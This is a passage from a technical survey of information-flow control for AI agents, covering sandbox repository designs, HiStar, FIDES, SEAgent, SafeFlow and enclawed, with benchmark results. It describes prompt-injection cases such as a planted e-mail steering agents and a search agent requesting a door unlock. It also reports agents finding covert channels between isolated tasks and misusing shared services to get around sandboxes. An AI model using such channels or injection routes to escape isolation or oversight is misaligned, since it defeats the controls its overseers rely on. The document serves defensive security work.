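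In Bell-LaPadula terms, the broker is a trusted subject because it receives requests from every compartment and sends packages back, so a flaw in it could expose all of them. It must handle each package format correctly, and it may have to delay its answers, because an unusually fast one can reveal that another agent has already asked for the same package. If it downloads packages on demand, it still needs an internet connection that agents may learn to misuse. A list of approved packages reduces that risk but brings back some of the inconvenience of the fixed copy.

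The table shows how each design would affect the paths that agents used in 2026, assuming one repository per agent in the first design.

| Path | One repository per agent | Read-only shared copy | Broker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Messages left in the repository | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked if it accepts only package requests |
| Sight of other agents' installations | Blocked | Blocked if it shows no usage records | Blocked, except perhaps through timing |
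| Material left by earlier runs | Blocked if OpenAI deletes each repository after use | Blocked | Blocked |
| Internet access through the repository | Open if the software has a flaw | Blocked if the server has no connection | Open if it downloads on demand and has a flaw |

The read-only copy is the best starting point for evaluations with predictable needs, because it removes both the message board and the main route to the internet. Agents that build their own packages could also each have a private storage area. A broker suits open-ended work better, because a fixed collection would often lack something the agents need. None of these designs helps if the sandboxes share some other writable service.

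### Changes to OpenAI's shared services

OpenAI blocked access to Artifactory from the affected research environment on 20 July and later removed the program from that environment. Under a broader plan described in its August report, OpenAI is isolating, restricting or replacing services that high-risk agents can still reach, so that agents cannot use them to get around the sandbox. It is also adding separate network controls around both the sandbox and the larger cluster of machines. The plan does not specify which measure will apply to each service.

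According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), by 18 August the company had removed potentially vulnerable shared services and reduced standing privileges, the access rights that programs hold all the time. It reported great cost and delays to its research. OpenAI restarted a large training run under the new requirements on 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026).

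OpenAI paused frontier training again in September and restarted it on 1 October, according to Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*. Agents in training now use an offline collection of web pages instead of the live internet, and only authorised agents may communicate. The collection resembles the read-only copy but holds web pages instead of packages.

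OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published on 23 October, covers tests in which the company's models attacked the new defences. One set checked for communication between isolated tasks. The agents found four channels, according to the-geek.ru's Russian news report *ИИ-агенты OpenAI наладили скрытую связь через кэш процессора*. Two used a shared processor, one used shared storage and one used a cache of security certificates in the offline web system. In most tests, researchers had told the agents which channel to use or how to use it, and most of the channels were slow. Engadget reports that OpenAI has since added monitoring checks for attempts by models to collaborate.

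## HiStar and FIDES: labels that travel with messages

HiStar, an operating system from 2006, controls where data may go after a program has read it. It gives every process and file a label. A process must take on the categories of whatever it reads, so the restriction moves with the data from one process to the next. FIDES, which Microsoft researchers published in 2025, does something similar for the text that passes through an AI agent. Either system can stop a program from sending out data it had permission to read. Covert channels remain in both, and FIDES works only if someone has labelled the data correctly.

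### A virus scanner with access to private files

A virus scanner has to read a user's private files, and the program that updates it has to use the internet. Zeldovich, Boyd-Wickizer and colleagues use this combination as their main example in *Making Information Flow Explicit in HiStar*. The scanner they use, the open-source ClamAV, has over 40,000 lines of code, too many to check by hand before each urgent update. On Linux, an attacker who controls the scanner can send files directly over the network or get a mail program to send them. The scanner can also leave a copy in the shared temporary folder, where the update program can read it and encode it in the order or timing of its update requests.

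HiStar blocks all these routes with one rule. In a revised version of the paper with the same title, Zeldovich, Boyd-Wickizer and colleagues (2011) describe a label as a plain set of categories. Data may flow from A to B only if B's label includes every secrecy category in A's. Suppose the user's files carry the category u.

1. The scanner starts with the label { } and asks to read a file labelled {u}. The kernel refuses.
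2. The scanner adds u to its own label and reads the file.
3. It tries to send a copy over the network, which has the label { }. The kernel refuses, because {u} is not a subset of { }.
4. It tries to leave a copy where the update program can read it. The kernel refuses again, for the same reason.
5. It reports its result to `wrap`, the 110-line program that started it. `wrap` has the right to remove u, and it shows the result on the user's screen.

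Any helper program that the scanner starts must also carry u. The update program cannot add u to its own label to read the files, because each process has a clearance that limits which categories it may take on.

In HiStar, a process's label changes only when the process requests it. HiStar's predecessor, Asbestos, changed a process's label automatically when a message arrived. Other processes could detect the change, so the label itself could be used to leak information.

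Isolation did not measurably slow the scan in this example. HiStar took 18.7 seconds to scan a 100-megabyte file with or without `wrap`, and Linux took the same time.

### Who may remove a category

In SELinux, the policy sets a fixed range of categories and an administrator decides who gets them. In HiStar, any process can create a category and becomes its owner. An owner may ignore that category when it reads or writes, which amounts to a right to declassify, and it can share ownership with other processes. If a process owns the set of categories O, it can move data from A to B when

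C(A) − O ⊆ C(B)

`wrap` owns u, so it can pass the scanner's result from {u} to { }. Owning one category gives a process no power over any other. This power is narrower than the exemption for a trusted subject in the Bell-LaPadula model, which covers everything the subject can read. HiStar also has no superuser. An administrator can delete a user's data to free up space but has no special right to read the data or remove their categories.

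In the company with three agents, the payroll software could create the category "payroll" and share ownership only with a short release program. The coordinator could then read the salary table by taking on "payroll", without owning the category. Everything it wrote afterwards would carry "payroll", and none of it would reach the travel agent unless the release program let it through. The company would have to check that program instead of trusting a language model.

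HiStar has practically no limit on the number of categories. Each category's name is a 61-bit number, so a computer that created a billion categories every second would take over 60 years to run out. The kernel generates the names by encrypting a counter, because processes could work out from an unencrypted count how many categories others had created.

There are so many categories that a caller can create one for a single question. Zeldovich and colleagues describe a telephone directory service that looks up one name at a time. A caller who wants to keep a query private creates a new category, q, and labels the query {q}. The service handles the query in a temporary copy of itself that also carries q. This copy can read the directory and return the number, but it cannot record the query anywhere that lacks q. The caller then removes q from the answer. Apart from covert channels, this solves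 Lampson's confinement problem for that call. An agent that looks things up for other agents could work the same way if it answered each question in a fresh session. A service that must update shared data could not use this method and would have to refuse labelled calls.

Deciding what to release is harder than controlling who releases it. `wrap` shows the scanner's result only to the user, who may see the files anyway. If `wrap` published a single bit, such as whether any file is infected, a malicious scanner could use that bit to reveal something else, for example whether a file contains a certain name. Zeldovich and colleagues therefore assume that the result may reveal any bit of the user's data.

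HiStar's login service runs the password check in a labelled process, so even a malicious checker can reveal only whether it accepted the password. Each guess still releases one bit, so the service also limits the number of guesses.

HiStar can let a labelled process reveal that it has finished, that it needs more storage or that it has created a file, only to make ordinary Unix programs easier to run. Revealing that a file was created releases the most information, because it includes the file's name. The category's owner decides whether to allow these releases, and `wrap` allows none for the scanner.

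### Covert channels through storage and timing

A storage channel uses some lasting property of the system that one process can change and another can observe. HiStar's designers found one in the way the kernel deletes a file once no folder links to it. The scanner could choose whether to link to the virus database from its private folder. The update program could then remove the links it knew about and test whether the database still existed, and each test would pass one bit.

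HiStar closes this channel by requiring a process to name both the file and the folder it uses to reach that file, and to have permission to read the folder. The update program cannot read the scanner's private folder, so it cannot use the scanner's link. Processes could also signal through the amount of free disk space, and HiStar limits this by giving each object a storage quota.

Timing channels are harder to close. The scanner can keep the processor busy or leave it idle, and another process can detect the difference by timing its own work. Zeldovich and colleagues say they do not know how to solve this problem. Many network services have to respond quickly, so an observer outside the machine may also be able to read the signal. `wrap` therefore limits the damage by stopping the scanner after a set time.

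To see how much a time limit helps, suppose a timing channel passes one bit every 10 milliseconds (an illustrative rate, not a measurement from HiStar).

1 bit / 0.01 s = 100 bits per second

256 bits / 100 bits per second = 2.56 seconds

A 256-bit encryption key would therefore pass in 2.56 seconds. The 18.7 seconds that HiStar needed for its test scan would be long enough to pass 1,870 bits, or seven such keys. Copying the whole 100-megabyte file at that rate would take about 93 days, so a time limit protects large collections of data much better than it protects keys, passwords or individual salaries. Even a channel 1,000 times slower would pass the key in about 43 minutes, and some agents run longer than that.

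Agents used a shared processor as a covert channel in OpenAI's tests of its new defences. A language model could also hide information in the word choices of a message that looks ordinary.

### FIDES: labels on the text inside an agent

HiStar, like SELinux, cannot tell apart the pieces of text in one agent's trajectory. FIDES can, because it labels each piece separately. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES as ordinary software built around the model. This software assembles the model's input, stores tool results and decides whether a tool call may go ahead.

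Each label has a confidentiality part, which lists the people who may read the data, and an integrity part, which marks the data as trusted or untrusted depending on whether an outsider could have written them. The Bell-LaPadula rules let the travel agent pass a hostile e-mail up to the coordinator, and the integrity part addresses this danger. HiStar has integrity categories for the same purpose.

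1. A tool returns a result with a label, either for the whole result or for each field. An e-mail's body might be untrusted even if its time stamp is trusted.
2. FIDES adds the result to the agent's context, the text that the model receives as input, and joins the result's label with the context's. The context becomes untrusted if either part is untrusted, and only people who may read both parts may read the combination.
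3. The model writes an answer or requests a tool call. Its output gets the label of everything in its input.
4. Before any tool call, FIDES compares the labels of the call and its arguments with the tool's policy. It runs the tool only if they comply.
5. The tool's result carries the labels of its arguments and of any stored data it read, and the loop begins again.

Two policies cover most tools. Under the first, FIDES allows a consequential action, such as a bank transfer, only if everything that influenced the call is trusted. A planted instruction makes the context untrusted, so the call fails whatever the instruction tells the model. The other policy applies to tools that send data. If S is the set of people who may read the data and R is the set of recipients, FIDES requires

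R ⊆ S

This supplies the label that the e-mail tool in OMNI-LEAK lacked. Rewording the message does not remove the label, because the label depends on what the model had in its input.

### Reader sets and categories

A set of permitted readers is another way to write a category label. Let H(c) be the people who hold category c. Data with the label C are open only to people who hold all of its categories:

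R(C) = the intersection of H(c) for every c in C

When two pieces of data are combined, their categories add up, so fewer people hold them all:

R(C₁ ∪ C₂) = R(C₁) ∩ R(C₂)

Suppose Ana and Ben hold "payroll", while Ben and Carla hold "travel". The trip-cost report has both categories, so only Ben may read it.

Reader sets can also be written as category labels. For each person, there is a category that everyone else holds, and it goes on any data that the person may not read. With four people, A to D, a document open to {A, B, C} has the category that excludes D, and one open to {B, C, D} has the category that excludes A. A summary of the two has both categories, so only B and C may read it. Denning's flow rule therefore applies to reader sets unchanged.

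Reader sets suit e-mail because the software can work them out from the sender and recipients of each message, without an administrator to define categories. Microsoft's *Information-flow control* gives an example in which Alex asks an agent to answer his e-mail. Priya has sent him a preview of the quarterly sales. Marco, who may not see the figures yet, has written to ask about them. Once the agent has read both messages, anything it writes has the reader set

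{Alex, Priya} ∩ {Alex, Marco} = {Alex}

The agent therefore cannot send Marco a reply without Alex's approval. If Priya had copied Marco on her message, the intersection would be {Alex, Marco} and the agent could send the reply. The rule prevents a leak here even though nobody has attacked the agent, much as it would in EAIR's simulated workplaces.

The rule would also block a reply that said only "thank you". After the agent has read ten messages, each between Alex and a different colleague, only Alex may read its output. This narrowing is called label creep, and it gives an agent good reason to avoid reading data it does not need.

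### Variables and a second model

FIDES slows the growth of the context's label by keeping some data out of the context. If a tool result has a more restrictive label than the context, FIDES stores the result in a variable and gives the planning model only the variable's name. When the model passes this name to another tool, FIDES replaces the name with the contents and checks the contents' own label.

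Suppose a model has to send a user the three latest e-mails as a chat message. The model calls the e-mail tool, receives a variable name such as `#read_emails_0`, and calls the chat tool to send the variable's contents. Because the model never reads the e-mails, an instruction in one of them cannot change the plan. The variable keeps its label, so the permitted-flow check still applies to the message.

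FIDES uses a second, quarantined model, which has no tools, to summarize the text, and stores the summary in a new variable. A planted instruction can still spoil the summary, for instance by making the quarantined model leave it blank. But the instruction cannot make that model call a tool, and the planning model does not see the instruction.

Some tasks depend on the content of the text. For example, a user might want the agent to create a calendar entry if one of the e-mails contains a meeting request.

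1. The agent reads the e-mails into a variable.
2. The quarantined model answers "yes" or "no" to the question of whether they contain a meeting request.
3. The planning model looks at this answer.
4. If it is "yes", the quarantined model extracts the details into another variable.
5. The planning model passes that variable to the calendar tool.

A yes-or-no answer gives the planning model only one bit from the e-mails, which leaves little room for a planted instruction. FIDES records each answer's type in its label and orders the types by how much information they can carry: a yes or no, a choice from a fixed list, or free text. A policy can then allow a yes or no from an untrusted source but block free text. When the data is confidential, such a policy declassifies a small, measured amount of it.

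Small releases add up, however. A choice among eight options carries three bits. If the planning model could run any yes-or-no query on a salary record, it could find an exact salary below $131,072 with 17 queries, because 2¹⁷ = 131,072. A policy that releases single bits of confidential data therefore also needs to limit the number of queries.

### Why a model's output carries every input label

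Tracking software can often follow a value from one variable to the next in an ordinary program. If the program adds up two hotel prices and never uses the salary it has loaded, the total does not need the category "payroll". But a language model computes each word from its whole input, and nobody has a reliable way to show that a particular passage had no influence on the output.

An output's wording is not enough to determine its label, because an order for a business-class seat can depend on a salary without stating it. The label must therefore be the union of the labels of everything in the model's input. If the context contains a salary table labeled {payroll}, a hotel's e-mail labeled {travel} and an office notice labeled { }, every output gets {payroll, travel}, even a correction to the notice's spelling. Costa and colleagues adopt this rule because they know of no precise way to carry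 labels through a model.

The rule also applies to messages between agents. If the coordinator sends its output to another agent, the receiver's context must take on {payroll, travel}, and so must everything the receiver writes from then on.

### Proposals for narrower labels

Costa and colleagues describe a method that Siddiqui and colleagues proposed in 2024. Software finds the messages that influenced the model's answer, then has the model write the answer again from those messages alone. The new answer needs only the labels of those messages, and it is about as useful as the original.

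This approach takes extra computation, and the second answer may lack something from the first. Information can also still leak indirectly. The model cannot copy from messages that are no longer in its input, but the software examined all the messages before choosing which to keep, so the choice may reveal something about those it left out.

RTBAS, a 2025 system from Zhong and colleagues, estimates which inputs affected the output. It uses either the model's attention (internal weights that indicate how much the model draws on each part of its input) or the judgement of another model. The agent can then do more before a check stops it. But if the estimate overlooks the salary table, the output loses the category "payroll" and the policy check lets it out. The check works as before, but it now relies on an estimated label, and an attacker can try to write text that makes the estimate wrong.

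A person can also change a label. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) ext, extends FIDES into a system called Prudentia, in which the agent may ask the user to endorse untrusted text. If an e-mail contains ten tasks that each need a consequential action, the user can approve the e-mail once instead of ten tool calls. The protection then depends on the user noticing a planted instruction in the e-mail. Kolluri and colleagues left out the equivalent for confidential data because whether someone may release a private document depends on the situation. They preferred to ask the user about each message that would send it out.

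### Results on AgentDojo

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, which has 97 user tasks and 36 attack goals in four simulated settings. They ran GPT-4o with several designs and averaged the results over five runs. The table shows the share of user tasks completed in runs without attacks and the number of successful injections in runs with attacks.

| Design | Workspace | Travel | Banking | Slack | Successful injections |
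|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, no checks | 75% | 70% | 99% | 93% | 152 |
| Ordinary agent with labels and checks | 37% | 73% | 38% | 20% | 0 |
| Variables only, with checks | 48% | 44% | 56% | 35% | 0 |
| FIDES without checks | 64% | 50% | 65% | 64% | 21 |
| FIDES with checks | 59% | 41% | 53% | 48% | 0 |

The policy checks stopped every attack, and hiding text in variables reduced the number of tasks they blocked. Averaged over the four settings, the checks lowered the ordinary agent's completion rate from 84% to 42%, while FIDES reached 50%. With the reasoning model o1, FIDES completed 16 percentage points more tasks than an ordinary agent under the same checks.

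The injection counts come from a manual review. AgentDojo's own scoring recorded three successful injections against FIDES with checks, but the researchers rejected them as errors or as actions the policies don't forbid, such as when planted text alters a message without changing which tools the agent uses.

Many tasks failed because FIDES blocked them by design. Some banking tasks ask the agent to read a file and carry out the instructions in it, which is also how a prompt injection works. Once the agent has read the file, its context is untrusted and FIDES blocks the payment. Other tasks failed because GPT-4o mixed up variable names or read data it did not need.

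AgentDojo has no labels, so Costa and colleagues marked a field as untrusted if at least one attack in the benchmark used it. This favoured FIDES, because a company would have to label its data without knowing where attacks will come from. The system also hid data only because they were untrusted, not because they were confidential. The results are therefore stronger evidence that FIDES protects against prompt injection than that it keeps the data of several agents apart. The Oracle team's test with three agents is more relevant to that separation, and there too the protection interfered with harmless tasks.

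Kolluri and colleagues argue that comparison with an unprotected agent overstates the drawbacks of protection, because companies usually require a person to approve that agent's consequential actions. They therefore counted approvals. With the model o3-mini, the ordinary agent completed 24.3% of AgentDojo's tasks without any approval, FIDES completed 50.1%, and Prudentia completed 59.1%. Prudentia does better partly because its planning model has access to the labels and policies and can avoid steps that would be refused. With o4-mini, Prudentia needed about 19 approvals over the whole benchmark, compared with 37 for FIDES, but completed slightly fewer tasks (73.2% against 75.7%).

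### Guarantees and assumptions in FIDES

For confidential data, Costa and colleagues prove a guarantee called explicit secrecy. Let g be the combined effect on stored data of any sequence of steps the agent carried out. If two sets of stored data, d₁ and d₂, have the same public parts, then g(d₁) and g(d₂) must too. Changing a secret while keeping the steps the same therefore cannot change anything public, so the steps do not copy the secret into a public place.

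The guarantee does not cover Denning's implicit flows, in which an observer learns something from the agent's choice of steps. If a salary determines which of two public brochures the agent sends to a hotel, either brochure passes the check. The guarantee also excludes timing and the length of network packets. Costa and colleagues considered a stronger property that would cover the choice of steps, but it would essentially forbid an agent from writing anything public after reading anything secret.

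Within these limits, the result does not depend on the model's good behaviour. An attacker may control every word the model writes, and the check still applies the same rule to the same labels. Everything else has to be right beforehand:

- **The labels must be correct.** FIDES infers who may read an e-mail from its sender and recipients, although someone may have forwarded it to others. An untrusted text with a trusted label can steer the agent freely.
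- **The tools must be honest.** A tool has to label its results and declare what data it reads and writes. If a tool secretly sends its arguments elsewhere, the policy check cannot detect it.
- **The policies must match what the tools do.** Even a web search can have a public effect, because the site that receives the query can record it.
- **The user and the agent's own instructions count as trusted.** FIDES does not protect against a malicious user or a planted instruction in a tool's description.

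In the tests by Kolluri and colleagues, a tool that sends data had to satisfy only one of the two policies. If the context was trusted, the agent could send restricted data to people outside the reader set, on the assumption that the user wanted this. Agents in EAIR and AgentLeak disclosed restricted data without any attack, which is good reason to doubt that assumption. To keep payroll and travel apart, a company would have to require R ⊆ S for every message and decide who may approve exceptions.

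### The 2026 implementation in Microsoft Agent Framework

In June 2026, Microsoft's documentation listed FIDES as an experimental, Python-only feature of Agent Framework, the company's toolkit for building AI agents. Once developers turn it on in an agent's configuration, the framework tracks labels, checks tool calls and, by default, stores untrusted results in variables. It can block a forbidden call, ask a person to approve it, or only track the labels so that developers can test a configuration before enforcing it.

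The documentation describes an agent that sorts bug reports on GitHub, a site for sharing program code. An attacker posts a report with a hidden request to read a file of passwords and publish it as a comment. The agent may read the file, but the file's contents are labeled "private" and the comment tool accepts only "public" data, so the framework stops the comment or asks a person about it.

Unlike the labels in the research paper, the built-in confidentiality labels have three ranked levels: public, private and user identity (for personal data and login details). Payroll data and travel data would both be "private", so the built-in labels cannot separate them. A company needs reader sets or categories to keep them apart.

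By default, the framework treats unlabelled tool results as untrusted and public. Microsoft describes this default as secure. It does protect integrity, because the framework treats unknown text as a possible attack, but it does not protect confidentiality in the same way. If a developer forgets to label the tool that reads a salary table, the framework treats the figures as public, and a limit on confidential data does not stop them from being sent. The untrusted label may still block the message, but only if the sending tool refuses untrusted contexts.

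The framework also keeps the conservative rule for combining labels. Once the main model has read an untrusted bug report, the rest of the run stays untrusted unless the developer removes the report. Microsoft is considering labels that apply to individual messages or that become less restrictive when the framework shortens the conversation.

Microsoft has built related prototypes for other software. GitHub Copilot CLI, a coding agent for the command line, has an experimental version that covers selected tools. GitHub's server for agents can label data from public repositories as public and untrusted, and data from private repositories as private and trusted. Labeling private data as trusted is risky if a colleague copies outside text into a private repository, because an instruction in that text would count as trusted.

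Labels can also travel between separate programs over the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting agents to tools. According to Microsoft, its prototype puts labels in a metadata field of each tool call and result, and a label's confidentiality part can list the permitted readers. If a company offers its travel agent to the coordinator as an MCP tool, both the request and the reply could carry labels. Programs that do not recognise the field still work but ignore it, so the label stops at the first such program.

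## SEAgent, SafeFlow and enclawed: mandatory labels inside agent software

SEAgent, SafeFlow and enclawed, all from 2026, keep the labels and the checks in the software that runs the agents, so the labels do not depend on a receiving program recognising them. SEAgent and SafeFlow trace how data moves from one agent to another and can block the tool call that would receive it. enclawed applies the Bell-LaPadula rules inside a personal assistant. Only enclawed comes with unranked categories, and its developer built it for a single user.

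| | SEAgent | SafeFlow | enclawed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position | Records messages and tool calls, and checks each new call before it runs | Records the whole workflow and holds back irreversible tool calls | Runs inside the assistant's own process and starts before any plug-in |
| What carries a label | Agents, tools and document databases | Requests, tasks, messages and tool calls | Subjects, objects and plug-ins |
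| Who assigns the labels | Developers, or a language model whose labels people then correct | A text matcher, a list of tool types and a language model | The organisation, which also approves who may sign plug-ins |
| Response to a violation | Blocks the call or asks the user, depending on the policy | Discards the call it held back | Refuses in the strict version, warns in the open one |

### SEAgent's attributes and policies

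Ji, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems*, define privilege escalation as any action by an agent beyond the minimum that the user's request requires. Software rarely knows that minimum in advance, so SEAgent looks for risky routes between sources of information and tools. It relies on fixed attributes:

| Labelled item | Attribute | Possible values |
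|---|---|---|
| Tool | What it operates on | Local, external, physical |
| Tool | Action | Read, write, execute |
| Tool | Sensitivity of the action | Low, moderate, high |
| Tool, document database | Privacy of what it returns | General, personal |
| Tool, document database, agent | Integrity | Trusted, unfiltered |

None of these attributes is a category. A tool that reads salaries and one that reads legal files could both be local, read-only, high-sensitivity, personal and trusted, so a policy based on these attributes would have to treat them the same.

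For each user request, SEAgent builds a graph of information flows. It adds an arrow when a user instructs an agent, an agent calls a tool, a tool or database returns a result, or one agent sends another a message. Before a tool runs, SEAgent compares the graph with its policies. A policy has three lines, in a format that Ji and colleagues based on SELinux. In their policy against prompt injection, the lines amount to this:

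- Goal: deny the call.
- Path: a tool A, then any node, then a tool B.
- Rule: A is external and returns unfiltered text, while B writes or executes something of moderate or high sensitivity.

Suppose a hotel's e-mail tells the travel agent to have the coordinator raise someone's salary. The request would pass from the mail tool through the travel agent and the coordinator to the tool that updates salaries. The mail tool is external and unfiltered, and the salary tool is a high-sensitivity tool that writes data, so the policy is meant to refuse the call regardless of how the e-mail is worded.

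It might not, because the policy has one wildcard between the two tools and this route has two agents there. Ji and colleagues intend wildcards to cover indirect routes, but the matching algorithm in their paper compares a pattern only with routes of the same length. Unless the released software treats the wildcard more broadly, a company would need a separate policy for each route length.

When several policies match a call, SEAgent applies the most specific one. When none matches, it allows the call. Type enforcement in SELinux, by contrast, permits only what its policy lists.

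A policy can also require SEAgent to prompt the user, who may refuse the call, allow it once or always allow calls that match the pattern. Choosing "always allow" adds a permanent exception that overrides the general policy. SEAgent's controls are therefore not fully mandatory where a policy requires a prompt, because a user in a hurry can weaken the rules for all later matching calls.

### How SEAgent treats memory

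SEAgent clears the agents' context and the graph after each request. If it kept both, a web search in one request could make a later, harmless request for a photo look like an attack. If it cleared only the graph, a web page could plant an instruction to act "on the next request", and SEAgent could no longer trace the instruction to its source.

SEAgent stores past user requests, tool results and retrieved documents with their sources so that agents can use them later. A language model picks the entries needed for the next request, but it returns only their numbers, so it cannot rewrite them. SEAgent then puts those entries back into the context and redraws the arrows from their sources. A hotel's e-mail from last week therefore still counts as unfiltered text from the mail tool.

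### An untrusted agent and a smart lock

Ji and colleagues demonstrate a multi-agent attack that is another example of the confused deputy problem. A user installs a third-party web-search agent in a home system that also has an agent for the door locks. The search agent cannot unlock the door itself, but its hidden instructions tell it to request that the door be unlocked before each search.

1. The user asks the search agent to look something up.
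2. The search agent broadcasts a request to unlock the front door.
3. The lock agent receives the request and calls the unlocking tool.

The attack worked in AIOS-AutoGen, where agents broadcast messages to one another. It also worked in the standard version of AutoGen and in a framework where agents send messages directly. The search agent does not have to be malicious, because an instruction planted in a search result can make a harmless search agent send the same request.

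SEAgent stops the malicious version with a policy that denies any route from an unfiltered agent to a tool whose sensitivity is not low. The search agent is unfiltered because it comes from an unverified source, and unlocking a door has high sensitivity. The policy would not apply to a benign search agent, because that agent would be trusted. The prompt-injection policy would then have to catch the search result, over the longer route where the wildcard matters.

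Ji and colleagues found no large benchmark for attacks involving untrusted agents or confused deputies, so the evidence on these attacks consists of case studies like this one.

### Attack success, false positives and overhead

SEAgent reduced attack success to zero in the larger tests. The table compares it with an unprotected agent and with IsolateGPT, an earlier defence that gives each tool its own isolated model.

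| Attack | No defence | IsolateGPT | SEAgent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection in AgentDojo | 39.1% | 0.8% | 0% |
| Harmful tool use in InjecAgent | 7–22% | 0% | 0% |
| Data theft in InjecAgent | 43–46% | 0% | 0% |
| Poisoned documents, an extension of InjecAgent | 50–80% | 3–55% | 0% |

Ji and colleagues wrote the policies for these kinds of attack and had people correct the labels first. The zeros therefore show that SEAgent reliably applies suitable rules when its labels are right, but not how well it would work with a company's own labels.

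Ji and colleagues measured false positives on a different benchmark, API-Bank, which has 52 tools for everyday tasks. SEAgent wrongly flagged none of the tasks that used one or two tools and 5.1% of those that used three or more, which was only two tasks. In both, the agent read Wikipedia and then tried to record health data or book an appointment. Ji and colleagues suggest labelling Wikipedia as trusted to prevent such cases. But anyone can edit Wikipedia, so this would give planted instructions a way past SEAgent. It also conflicts with their own labelling instructions, which classify information from public channels as unfiltered.

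The policy checks took three to six milliseconds on average. The memory system had a larger effect. In short API-Bank conversations, it raised the time for a one-tool task from 1.8 to 5.8 seconds. The share of correct tool calls fell from 73.0% to 68.3% overall and from 74.4% to 50.0% in tasks with two tools. These drops are hard to reconcile with the paper's conclusion that usability did not noticeably suffer.

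Ji and colleagues tested SEAgent on a multi-agent benchmark from AWS, with nine agents for travel planning and five for mortgages. Compared with a system that kept its full history, SEAgent used 32% fewer tokens on travel planning and 39% fewer on mortgages. It also completed slightly more of the travel tasks and clearly more of the mortgage tasks. However, they ran the test without policies, because the tools were simulated by a language model and could not be labeled. Nobody has yet measured how often SEAgent's rules would block harmless work among several agents.

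### Labels assigned by a language model

Someone has to label every tool before SEAgent can protect anything. Ji and colleagues recommend that developers do this, because developers know how their tools work. For the benchmarks, the researchers had OpenAI's o1 model propose labels from each tool's description, and then had people review them.

To check this method, o1 and human annotators independently labelled the 80 tools in InjecAgent. Ji and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for agreement no better than chance and 1 for complete agreement. Kappa was 0.95 overall, with 1.00 for what a tool operates on, 0.92 for integrity, 0.89 for action and 0.87 for privacy, but only 0.77 for sensitivity.

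All four kinds of policy in the tests depend on sensitivity. The model gave a tool that opens web pages low sensitivity, whereas the human annotators chose moderate because the tool can lead a user to a phishing site. With the model's label, the prompt-injection policy does not match, so SEAgent allows the call by default. A hotel's e-mail could then send the travel agent to any page the attacker chose, with no warning to the user.

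The policy against data theft blocks e-mail after an agent has used a tool that is labelled as returning personal data and as highly sensitive. If the model made a similar error and labelled the salary reader "personal" but only "moderate", the policy would let the agent e-mail the salaries. A label that is too strict is easier to find, because it blocks legitimate work and somebody complains. Human reviewers should therefore concentrate on tools labelled as low or moderate sensitivity and on those labelled trusted.

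A correct label can also be too coarse. If one database tool reads both salaries and bookings, SEAgent uses the same attributes for both results. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) calls label granularity an open problem and suggests that a web agent could label each piece of text by the site it came from.

*APPA* (2026) treats unlabelled tools more cautiously. It records such a tool as an unresolved source instead of guessing its label, and a check passes only if it would also pass once a developer had supplied the missing label. This prevents SEAgent's silent failure when labels are missing, but not when they are wrong.

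### How SafeFlow copies labels and releases actions

SEAgent labels tools and uses its graph to work out where data travels, whereas SafeFlow labels tasks and messages and copies those labels as the work moves between agents. *SafeFlow* (Dai, Ying and colleagues, 2026) is designed for harmful requests that a planner splits into harmless-looking parts. For example, one agent retrieves a secret, another rewrites it and a third sends it out, but no step looks obviously wrong on its own.

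The default version has seven labels. Two mark protected sources (sensitive data and login credentials), and four mark risky actions (sending data outside, privileged execution, running code and destructive writes). The seventh marks attempts to override the instructions of a planner or another controlling component.

In the paper's main example, a user asks for the login token in a configuration file by e-mail.

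1. SafeFlow labels the request as sensitive, as involving credentials and as an outside transmission. A text matcher, a list of tool types and a language model each propose labels, and SafeFlow keeps them all if they disagree.
2. The planner divides the work among three agents, and each task inherits the labels.
3. The first agent reads the file and sends part of it to the second. The message carries the labels.
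4. The second agent rewrites the text and sends it to the third. The labels remain even if the new text no longer looks like a credential.
5. The third agent prepares the e-mail. SafeFlow holds it back because sending it is irreversible.
6. SafeFlow examines the whole route, finds that it runs from a credential to an outside address, and discards the e-mail.

Labels accumulate along the route, much as they do under Denning's join. SafeFlow removes them only at an action it has held back, and only under an explicit release rule. The action must be necessary for the assigned harmless task, its target must be authorised for that task, and the route must not match a forbidden pattern. A language model can point to evidence that these conditions are met, but its explanation cannot release the action.

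Applied strictly, the last condition would stop a payroll agent from sending salary data to the company's bank unless the company first narrowed the forbidden pattern. Missing authorisation records can also block legitimate actions, because SafeFlow keeps an action on hold while it cannot verify the target.

Fixed rules copy the labels and perform the final check, but language models label the request, plan the tasks and reconstruct what each agent was doing. If the models miss a secret when labeling the request, there is no label for the rules to copy.

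### SafeFlow's test results

Dai and colleagues tested 110 harmful cases from each of four benchmarks. Attacks succeeded in 69.3% of cases without a defence, 12.7% with SafeFlow (56 of 440; 95% confidence interval 9.9% to 16.2%), and 27.5% with the best of three other defences. By design, those three inspected only the prompt and the next action, so the comparison mostly shows the value of examining the whole workflow.

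Another experiment varied the number of labels and how far they travelled:

| Version | Successful attacks | Harmless tasks completed | False positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 labels | 22.1% | 88.7% | 5.4% |
| 7 labels (default) | 12.7% | 90.6% | 5.9% |
| 10 labels | 10.4% | 91.2% | 6.1% |
| 14 labels | 8.9% | 91.5% | 7.4% |
| 7 labels, of which only three pass between agents | 22.8% | 88.7% | 6.3% |

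The last row is the most useful for systems with several agents. SafeFlow still detected risky actions locally, but attack success almost doubled when four of the labels did not travel with messages. This supports copying labels with every message.

Attackers who knew what to hide succeeded more often, in 22.7% of cases on average, by disguising the source of the data, splitting the task further or obscuring the tool and its target. Planted text can also mislead the language model that reconstructs the workflow. A false claim of authorisation raised attack success from 12.7% to 15.4%. The increase was probably small because the model cannot release an action on its own. On average, SafeFlow added 3.7 model calls and 8.8 seconds to each harmful workflow.

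One attack in eight still succeeds, which is too many for a barrier between departments. The benchmarks also test harmful requests, such as running dangerous code, but not whether one department's agent can get another department's data.

### Ranks and categories in enclawed

*enclawed* (Metere, 2026) describes a modified version of OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant that connects language models to chat services and other tools. The modified version is designed for regulated work, such as healthcare, finance and defence, and its checks start before any plug-in loads. The strict version rejects plug-ins without a valid signature and limits which network addresses the assistant may contact, while the open version mostly gives warnings.

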